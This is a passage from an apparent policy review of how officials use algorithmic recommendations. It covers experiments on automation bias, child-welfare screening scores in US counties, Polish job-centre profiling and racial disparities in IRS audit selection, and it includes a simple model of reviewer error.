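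Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that AI recommendations had a much stronger influence on 528 online volunteers in the United States. The volunteers had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job such as nurse practitioner or housekeeper. Two white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men were equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that they could set the bias exactly, and based the "moderate" level on tests of real language models. For high-status jobs, the volunteers' choices nearly reproduced whatever bias was in the recommendations.

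| Simulated AI | Recommendations that favoured white candidates | Estimated chance that a volunteer favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

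The four main candidates were equally good, so nobody who followed the AI picked a worse one. The experiment therefore measures how much AI recommendations sway close calls, not how many of a tool's errors a reviewer would miss. Close calls matter in hiring because an office that lets a biased tool break every tie will discriminate. Some volunteers were careless, and Wilson and colleagues discarded 345 of 2,300 trials because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended.

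A military study allows a more direct count of errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

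When the AI was wrong and the picture showed enough to prove it, cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%. These figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. (The paper also gives rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, but those are shares of all the easier AI trials, including the ones where the advice was right.)

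Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. The counts do not support that interpretation. For cadets, the figure is 229 of 516 trials, but the AI's advice could have been correct in only about half of the 516. Cadets would therefore have had to reject nearly 90% of the correct advice, even though they had correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft. The researchers seem to have counted every trial in which a participant kept their first answer, including those in which that answer already matched the AI's.

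### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from how each team defined overreliance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert. Wilson and colleagues compared choices made with and without advice, Kahn and colleagues counted switches to a wrong answer, and Gaudeul and colleagues asked whether following the AI would have paid better. Someone who takes anybody's advice on a close call would show no automation bias in the Dutch experiments but a lot in the American one.

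The experiments also differed in how much evidence participants had besides the recommendation. Wilson's volunteers had to choose between equally good candidates in about a minute each, so the recommendation was one of the few things that set the candidates apart. The cadets could check the wings and tail, and the Dutch participants had contrary evidence in front of them. An official who reads only an AI summary is in a position more like the volunteers' than the cadets'.

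Whether people answer before they see the advice probably matters as well. Kahn and colleagues had people answer first and reminded them of that answer before they could revise it. People dislike changing an answer they have already given, so this design should make them less likely to switch to the advice, whether it is good or bad. The volunteers and the professionals, by contrast, saw the advice alongside the applications.

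Volunteers are a poor guide to how officials use AI advice. Wilson and colleagues paid participants a flat $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, and careless choices had no consequences for them. A large review of generative AI experiments, discussed below, found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. But the kind of participant doesn't fully explain the differences in results, because Dutch police officers followed advice selectively and Dutch civil servants did not. Both groups also judged made-up cases without a backlog or a supervisor, so researchers have had to study those pressures in working agencies.

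### What a reviewer adds to a tool

A simple model helps to put these findings on one scale. Suppose a tool's output is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong outputs and mistakenly overturns a share *w* of the correct ones. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

The first term counts the tool's errors that the reviewer misses, and the second counts errors that the reviewer introduces. If *e* = 0.10, *c* = 0.30 and *w* = 0.02, then 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the reviewer catches 30 and misses 70. The reviewer also overturns 18 of the 900 correct outputs. That leaves 88 wrong decisions, so review lowers the error rate only from 10% to 8.8%.

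Review helps only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, that is, if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*w*. A reviewer who improves the results of an error-prone tool can therefore make the results of a more accurate tool worse.

| Tool's error rate | Error rate after review (*c* = 0.30, *w* = 0.02) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22.4% |
| 10% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 2% | 3.4% |

This reviewer breaks even when the tool errs in 6.25% of cases. As tools improve, reviewers must be more careful about what they overturn, or the agency would do better to have them check fewer cases. Ignoring the tool can also increase errors. A reviewer who disagreed with it 45% of the time, whether it was right or wrong, would raise a 10% error rate to 46%.

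The value of *e* depends on which cases the official sees. In the worked example on benefit claims, the tool erred in about 5% of all claims, but 4,950 of its 5,850 flags were false, so *e* is about 0.85 among flagged claims. Reviewing flagged claims therefore does far more good than the tool's overall accuracy suggests, but a reviewer with *c* = 0.30 would still miss 3,465 of the false flags and spare only 1,485 claimants a wrongful letter.

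An average value of *c* can also hide selective adherence. Suppose the tool errs in 10% of cases for each of two groups, and reviewers catch 40% of its errors about the first group but only 20% about the second, because the errors about the second match a stereotype. The average is still 30%, but for every 1,000 cases in each group, reviewers miss 60 errors about the first and 80 about the second.

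The model is crude because it treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes that overturning a wrong output always gives the right answer. But it explains the main result of the research on human-AI teams. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results, mostly from before generative AI. It measured differences in standard deviations, the usual way to combine experiments that use different scales. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23. The shortfall appeared mainly in decision tasks, and MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) describes creative tasks as more promising.

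Newer experiments have not overturned this pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and the individual results vary widely. The second comparison is also demanding, because an agency often does not know in advance whether its staff or its tool is better.

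The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that mixed human and machine diagnoses were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone. Doctors and AI made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. Combining separate opinions preserves those differences, but they may be lost when a single official reads the tool's answer before forming a view.

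### Tests of remedies

A remedy has to raise *c* without raising *w* too far. Suppose training makes the reviewer in the 10% example more suspicious, so that *c* doubles to 0.60 but *w* rises from 0.02 to 0.06. The reviewer catches twice as many errors, but the final error rate rises from 8.8% to 9.4%. This increase can go undetected in an experiment that reports only how often people reject bad advice.

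If officials record a judgement before they see the tool's output, the agency gets an independent opinion and can tell when the tool changed it. All of Kahn's participants worked this way, and most did not switch to wrong advice. But the study had no group that saw the advice first, so it doesn't show how much the order contributed. The medical study indirectly supports deciding first, since its gains depended on people and AI making different mistakes. Deciding first takes more time, because the official has to read the whole file in every case.

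The evidence on explanations is mixed. Selten and colleagues found that explanations had no effect on police officers' trust in recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Gaudeul and colleagues showed every AI-assisted participant how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and the discriminatory AI still shifted their choices. In the 2026 review, by contrast, people gained more from AI when it provided explanations, though the reviewers call this comparison exploratory because studies that used explanations may have differed in other ways. These findings can all be true, because if the AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people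 to follow it will raise average performance without helping them notice when it is wrong.

**Training and warnings.** West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest this helps explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. Their data can't separate the effect of the training from other differences between the groups. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers correct. The public got 52%, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a participant's background in AI made no detectable difference in the same analysis.

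Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them that a system had undergone extensive testing, while the public reacted about equally to both descriptions of the testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the system described as extensively tested was right no more often than the other. Officials who learn to trust tested tools will need test results that hold for the cases their own office handles.

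Wilson and colleagues tried a different kind of training, in which some volunteers took an implicit association test, a sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations, before screening résumés. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that this reduced bias by 13%. The paper's findings are more tentative, because task order had a statistically significant effect that depended on job status, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was significant. Scepticism did not reliably protect volunteers from the AI's influence either. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, volunteers who rated its recommendations as poor still shifted strongly towards those candidates.

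An agency can plant cases with known mistakes in the queue to see whether officials catch them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so occasional planted errors might keep officials looking for mistakes. None of the experiments described here tests whether they do, because the researchers used wrong advice to measure reliance, not to reduce it.

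Planted cases are useful even if they don't make officials more vigilant, because an agency can use them to estimate *c*. If officials catch 30 of 100 planted errors, *c* is probably between about 21% and 39%. To estimate *w*, the agency also needs a set of outputs that it has independently confirmed are correct. Staff must remove the planted cases before any letter goes out.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

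Some scholars doubt that rules should rely on the reviewer at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the best-known case, based on a survey of 41 such policies. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't. He also argues that the policies cause harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed or controversial tool and cite the human reviewer as the safeguard. This gives the public a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies escape responsibility.

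The 10% example illustrates this worry. The agency could truthfully say that an official checks every output, and 88 decisions in 1,000 would still be wrong. Under the OPM hiring memo, such review can take a screening tool out of the high-impact category, which makes it more important that the review is effective.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and present empirical evidence that the proposed form of human review works. It could adopt the tool only after the public had reviewed and approved these justifications through a democratic process.

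One objection is that Green's reading of the evidence is too pessimistic. Dutch civil servants showed neither bias, and cadets rarely switched to wrong advice. The researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine accept that oversight often fails but cite successes, including child-welfare staff who corrected an algorithm's mistakes. They want the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, to also require testing that oversight. This objection weakens the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it matters little for Green's proposal, which already allows human review where an agency can show that it works.

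In both of Vaccaro's reviews, people did better with AI than without it, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Defenders of these tools can also argue that the realistic alternative is often an official working alone, and that an agency that waits for perfect oversight may keep a worse process in the meantime. That argument supports using the tools, but Green disputes a different claim, that a reviewer makes them safe.

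Human review also has purposes other than accuracy. Wilson and colleagues list some that earlier writers have given, including flexibility, accountability and reasons that a person can challenge. A claimant may reasonably want an official who can listen to unusual circumstances and answer for the result. That is a good reason to keep officials involved, provided they have the time and authority to overrule the output, but it does not show that they will notice its errors.

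Individual correction can make a system less accurate. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes a hypothetical algorithm that grades students. If mainly wealthy parents appeal against low grades that were correct, and human reviewers give in, the total number of errors rises. This raises *w* in the model and benefits people who know how to complain. The essay's conclusion is that people should have a right to a well-calibrated instrument, which is close to Green's position. Gaudeul and colleagues reach a similar view from their experiment and recommend clear guidance on when to override the AI and regular monitoring of the decisions for bias.

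The evidence so far supports Green's view that an agency should have to show that its review is effective, not merely assign a reviewer. It could do this by planting errors for reviewers to catch and having some cases checked independently. His demand for public approval has a different basis, because a tool with excellent reviewers can still serve a purpose the public rejects.

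## How officials use recommendations in working agencies

Child-protection hotlines provide some of the best evidence on whether officials correct a tool's mistakes in real cases. Staff have only minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. If they don't investigate a dangerous home, a child may be hurt, but a needless investigation can be intrusive and frightening for a family. Several American counties give these staff a risk score, so researchers can compare the scores with staff decisions and what later happened to the children.

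### Call screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used such a score since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, but its call screeners choose which of the other reports, mostly of neglect, to investigate. A screener reads the report and looks up the family in a database that combines child-protection records with arrest records and other county data. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which returns a number from 1 to 20.

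*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the original version. One model estimated each child's chance of being removed from home, and another estimated the chance of a further report. The screener saw the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". The label was misleading because the screener could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval. The tool gave no reasons for its scores.

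After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of real values, so screeners had sometimes seen the wrong score. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some put a report on the wrong side of the mandatory threshold. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

Screeners did well when the tool understated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem justified, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the reports with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others. When the tool overstated the risk, the pattern was weaker and appeared only among the highest scores. Screeners investigated 66% of all reports labelled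 mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

The screeners probably did not notice the fault. They seem to have judged each family from the report and the underlying records, which they could still open and which showed the correct history. The 57% is not an error rate, because a family with a lower score may still need a visit. But the study shows experienced staff compensating for a faulty tool in real cases, even when disagreeing with it required a supervisor's approval.

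De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that experience mattered, since these screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a later study of hotline screening, supports this view. Newer workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior staff who had worked without the tool. Staff turnover could therefore weaken a county's protection against bad scores.

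### Race, removals and the tool's present status

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool did not significantly change racial gaps in its first 17 months. Using data up to 2020, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan found in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026) that the tool narrowed them. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points and the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%.

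Most of the change came from high-scoring reports, for which the tool recommends an investigation by default and a supervisor must override that recommendation to close the case. Judged by later removals, screeners also ordered fewer needless investigations and missed fewer dangers, for both Black and White children. Vaithianathan led the team that built the tool and Putnam-Hornstein belonged to it, so they have an interest in the result. However, they checked the finding on removals against abuse reports, which the county must investigate regardless of the score.

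Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises a Stanford evaluation in which the share of investigated families with a case opened for services fell by 20% after the county introduced the tool. The county changed other policies at the same time. It attributes the fall mainly to changes other than the tool, because the share also fell, by 18.4%, for abuse reports, where the score played no part in screening.

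The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use, and Allegheny County (2024) lists Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties among the other users of such aids. AP reporters found that the tool considered whether parents had disabilities, which led to a civil rights investigation by the US Justice Department. No outcome appears to be public. WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter* reports that Andrew and Lauren Hackney, an intellectually disabled couple whose daughter the county removed in 2021, sued the county and six of its staff in 2024. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group critical of child removals, reported in April that a federal judge had refused to dismiss the case. Families cannot find out their scores, according to an AP report republished by the Pulitzer Center, so they cannot tell whether a screener relied on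 a wrong one.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies either compare time periods or use an accident as a natural experiment. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, which found that giving officials access to a tool's score reduced harm to children.

Between November 2020 and March 2022 the county received reports on 4,681 children in the trial. For a random half of households, the team deciding whether to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal from home within two years. The other households had no score on the screen, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. A team of about five staff heard the allegation read aloud, looked up the score if there was one, and talked until they agreed. They did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73%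 of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records, which neither the teams nor the tool's developers had. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to 13, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046), and the estimates showed declines in all six. The share of children with the worst index values fell from 1.5% to 0.6%. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but its statistical evidence is the strongest of the three (*p* = 0.004).

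The teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate, not by investigating more of them. They did not investigate more high-scoring children, so they were not simply obeying the score. The children they left uninvestigated had less harm afterwards than uninvestigated children in the control group. Investigators found an injury in about 11% of the cases they were sent to, compared with 6% without the score.

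In their discussion notes, teams with access to the score more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often used words that separate past events from new ones. Almost all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty recorded in the notes. Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising a long and disorganised family history, which left the team more time to think about the new allegation, which the tool did not use. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted staff to think harder about the history.

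The findings on disparities are encouraging but less certain. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With it, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. Gaps in hospital harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed by an estimated 50 to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a problem with a command in their statistics software. Allegheny County's 2023 summary still lists the reduction as significant.

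Grimon and Mills estimated that children would have fared no better if the county had automatically investigated the 30% with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the software, outcomes would have been about the same as under staff who could see the score. The county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families. The Colorado teams therefore appear to be an exception to the average shortfall that Vaccaro and colleagues found in human-AI teams, perhaps because the staff had information that the software lacked.

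### Why other offices saw smaller effects

A second randomised trial also found benefits, but staff followed the score more directly. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors use the score to decide which cases need closer scrutiny. With the score, the county placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

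Elsewhere the effects were small. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used a natural experiment in a western US county, where the computer system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Morning teams investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports, but the score did not change how many high-risk reports they investigated, and its influence faded over time. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) found that, across 121 counties, adopting such tools for use during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment findings by only about 1%.

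Transcripts of staff meetings help explain why a score may change so little. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed discussions of 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, where a random subset of teams could see a score. They found only two decisions that a high score had changed. Staff dismissed mid-range scores as useless. They never questioned a score that matched their view, but looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong when it didn't. This closely resembles the selective adherence that Selten and colleagues found among Dutch police officers.

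Some of the reasons were good. One team closed a case with a score of 19 because the family's earlier problems were old and the agency had already investigated them. Other reasons were guesses, because many staff did not know what data the tool used. For instance, they expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use criminal records.

When staff see the score may also affect how much they use it. In Douglas County, staff looked at the score after forming a first view, while the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial saw it before they deliberated. If the order does matter, deciding first has a drawback, because staff may also ignore a good score. The two counties differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. The Douglas transcripts also can't show whether the tool helped children, because the researchers looked for announced changes of mind and would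 not have counted a score that led a team to ask one more question about custody.

### What staff know that the tool does not

Staff in all of these offices could sensibly overrule the tool because they had evidence that it lacked. They had read the new allegation, and they knew which callers tended to be reliable, whether a counsellor was already visiting the family, and where the child slept. Haim and Vaithianathan point out that a score based only on history cannot match the legal test for an investigation, which depends largely on what the caller has just reported.

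Adding more agency data does not necessarily close this gap, because forms can leave out important information. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, compared an older risk form from Washington State with the notes of the caseworkers who filled it in. In 31.5% of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no such risk. One of the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating was how well the caseworker thought the parents cooperated with the agency. A model trained on these forms would learn the caseworkers' opinions of parents along with the facts, and the scores it gave later caseworkers would reflect both.

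None of these studies tested case summaries written by a language model. Their results may not apply to such summaries, because an official given a score still has the report to read, while a summary is often meant to make reading it unnecessary.

### Poland's job centres and the UK Home Office

Clerks at Polish job centres could overrule the software that profiled unemployed people, but they had little reason to. From 2014, a clerk asked each unemployed person a set of questions, and the software sorted the person into one of three profiles that determined what help the centre could offer. People in the third profile, whom the software rated as furthest from finding work, could expect very little. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases.

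The group's explanations were lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react and a belief that the software was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government ended it in 2019.

The design of a form can discourage disagreement too. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend which immigration cases officials should act on. In November 2024 the Guardian reported, from training material obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials had to give a written reason to reject a recommendation but could accept one without explanation. The Home Office said that officials consider every recommendation on its merits. The training material does not show how often officials accepted a recommendation because rejecting it took more work.

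Officials do not always rubber-stamp a recommendation when overriding it takes extra work. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close reports labelled mandatory, yet they still closed about a third of them. The default probably did some good, since Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps shrank most among the reports it affected. Making overrides harder leads officials to follow the tool more often, which helps when the tool is right and does harm when it is wrong. An agency that wants reasons on file could ask officials for a short one whether they agree or disagree with the tool, so that agreeing is no longer quicker.

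Workload and managers also affect whether officials follow a recommendation. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, which was long enough to argue about a score. Even so, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score". A daily target for closed cases would probably add to the pressure, because disagreement takes time that could be spent closing cases. None of these studies measured the effect of targets directly.

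### How to read an override rate

The override rate is the share of a tool's outputs that officials reject, and very different offices can have the same rate.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs that officials reject | 36 | 30 |
| Correct outputs that officials reject | 14 | 20 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong final decisions | 18 | 190 |

Office A's staff catch 90% of the tool's errors and Office B's catch 15%. In the earlier model, the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*, which depends on three unknowns: the tool's error rate (*e*), the share of errors that staff catch (*c*) and the share of correct outputs they wrongly reject (*w*).

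Clerks changed 0.58% of the profiles that the Polish software assigned. If 5% of its profiles were wrong, for example, the clerks corrected at most 12% of its mistakes. The count of changes may also miss some disagreement, because a clerk who wanted a different profile could have recorded a borderline answer differently so that the software assigned that profile.

A high rejection rate is also ambiguous. Allegheny's screeners rejected 34% of the mandatory labels, which could mean that they reviewed cases carefully or that they habitually ignored the tool. Their 43% rejection rate for labels produced by the fault is more informative, but De-Arteaga and colleagues could calculate it only because they knew which scores were wrong.

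Even a good measure of how often officials disagree with a tool can miss the tool's effect. In Grimon and Mills's trial, staff investigated high-scoring children no more often when they could see the score, but hospital records differed between families whose scores were visible and those whose scores were hidden. The researchers could attribute this difference to the tool because the county had hidden the score for a random half of families. An auditor who checked only how closely decisions followed the scores would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

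## Tests of models that choose whom to investigate

Sometimes no official checks a model's choice of whom to investigate. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses an automated program to select most of its audits of low-income workers, and no examiner reviews the selection before the audit letter goes out. In such cases, testing the model is the main way to find its mistakes. Two detailed tests, of US tax audits and of welfare applications in Amsterdam, show how much the results depend on what the agency has the model predict.

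### How a model learns whom to investigate

A learned model uses a formula derived from past cases to predict each case's label (the recorded result, such as "wrong" or "correct") from its features, such as income or earlier claims. The agency then investigates new cases that score above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more wrong claims but also produces more false positives.

If an agency has checked some districts more than others, its labels will capture a larger share of the errors in those districts. Suppose two districts have 10,000 claims each, and 5% of claims are wrong in both. Investigators have checked 2,000 claims in the north and found 100 wrong, and checked 500 in the south and found 25 wrong. If the agency labels every unchecked claim "correct" and trains a model on all 20,000, the model will rate northern claims as four times as risky (1% against 0.25%). The agency will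 then send more investigators north, where they will find more errors and appear to confirm the model's ratings.

Training only on the checked claims avoids that mistake but can introduce another. If investigators opened southern files only after a tip-off, perhaps 20% of the files they opened would contain errors, and the model would overestimate the risk in the south. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an agency knows the truth only about the cases it chose to examine. The remedy is to investigate a random sample. If the agency checked 1,000 random claims in each district, it would find about 50 errors in each and could see that the districts' error rates do not differ.

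A random sample does not help if the labels are wrong. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports in *Tax Enforcement* (2024) that the IRS counts an audit as having found an error even when the taxpayer just did not reply. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are more likely not to respond. Suppose the IRS audits 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 200 in each are ineligible. If 10% of the eligible people in the first group and 30% in the second fail to reply, the IRS will record 280 errors in the first group and 440 in the second. GAO warns that because the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it may select the kinds of returns whose filers don't answer letters.

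### The racial gap in US tax audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of such a system. It covers about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits, and the research team included IRS and Treasury staff. Much of the study concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for low- and middle-income workers that depends on their earnings and the number of children they support. The IRS conducts most EITC audits by mail and usually withholds the refund until the audit is over.

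The IRS does not record race, so the researchers used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose 12% of the population is Black, a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname is twice as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in the neighbourhood. Multiplying the starting odds of 12/88 by 3 × 2 × 4 gives odds of about 3.3, or a probability of 77%. This assumes that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true, but the results changed little when the team used location alone.

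The researchers then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. Let *b* be a taxpayer's probability of being Black, and let *Y* be 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it did not.

- The weighted estimate takes Σ*bY*/Σ*b* as the audit rate for Black taxpayers and Σ(1 − *b*)*Y*/Σ(1 − *b*) as the rate for everyone else. It understates the gap if, among people with the same *b*, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often.
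- The regression estimate measures how much the audit rate rises as *b* goes from 0 to 1. It overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher *b* more often, for instance because they tend to be poorer.

Both conditions held among about 2.5 million taxpayers whose self-reported race the team found in North Carolina voter records, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. By these estimates, the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than the rate for other taxpayers, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high.

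Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often than others, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than most people, but this explains only about a fifth of the audit gap in the researchers' main breakdown. About 70% comes from the difference in audit rates between Black and other EITC claimants, though other reasonable breakdowns put that share between 32% and 83%. By the weighted estimate, the IRS audited about 3.0% of Black claimants and 1.0% of others. KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates* reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but received 43% of EITC audits.

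### How the target changes who is audited

To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know what audits would have found on returns the IRS had not selected. The IRS audits a small random sample of returns each year, almost line by line, to estimate how much tax people fail to report. The researchers pooled nearly 72,000 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 and used the EITC returns among them as a test population. They ranked these returns by different targets and simulated audits of the top 1.45%, the actual audit rate for EITC claimants. Some rankings used a model's predictions, while others used the true audit results, which no agency could know in advance, to show what a perfect model would do.

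| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

A model built to find overclaimed credits selects Black claimants more often than other claimants, while one built to find all unpaid tax selects them less often. Credits depend largely on children, and the random audits found wrongly claimed dependants on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The researchers suggest that family structure contributes to this difference, since the rules often prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child whom they help support. But the largest sums of unpaid tax come from people who hide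 so much business income that they appear poor enough for the EITC, and few of them are Black.

The IRS keeps its selection formula confidential, so the researchers could publish only an approximation. Their credit-overclaim model produced nearly the same audit rates as the real system, and public documents describe the IRS's main EITC program as a search for ineligible credit claims. The choice of target therefore probably caused much of the gap.

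Another choice is whether a model looks for any error or for the largest errors. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) describes the IRS's selection model as historically a classifier, which predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported. Such a model can rank a near-certain $150 mistake above a probable $15,000 one. Elzayn and colleagues tested this approach by training models to predict any error of at least $100. Compared with ranking by dollars, this raised the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others when the target was total tax, but lowered it when the target was credits. The definition of an error mattered more than whether the model ranked returns by the size of the error.

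Prediction mistakes widened the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants. Identifying overclaimed credits without error would have produced a gap of 1.1 percentage points, compared with the actual 2.0. Missing data is one likely cause. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and the father's identity was missing for about 54% of the children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 37% for others. When the researchers removed six features from their own credit model, it performed about as well at the actual audit rate and produced a much smaller gap.

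Targeting total tax instead of the credit would make audits more expensive. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. A model that targeted total tax would choose returns with substantial business income 93% of the time instead of 3%. By these figures, the average cost of an audit would rise from roughly $33 to $345. The returns it selected had on average $10,164 of underreported tax, compared with $5,952 for the credit model, so the extra audit cost is small relative to the extra tax. But these tax amounts come from unusually thorough audits and don't account for appeals or debts the IRS never collects. With a fixed staff, the IRS would also have to audit far fewer EITC returns.

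### What the IRS did next

In a letter to the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS accepted the study's general findings and promised many fewer mail audits of credit claims (IRS, 2023). It also said it had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. In fiscal year 2024, the responsible division started 86,521 EITC audits, 53% fewer than the year before, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS.

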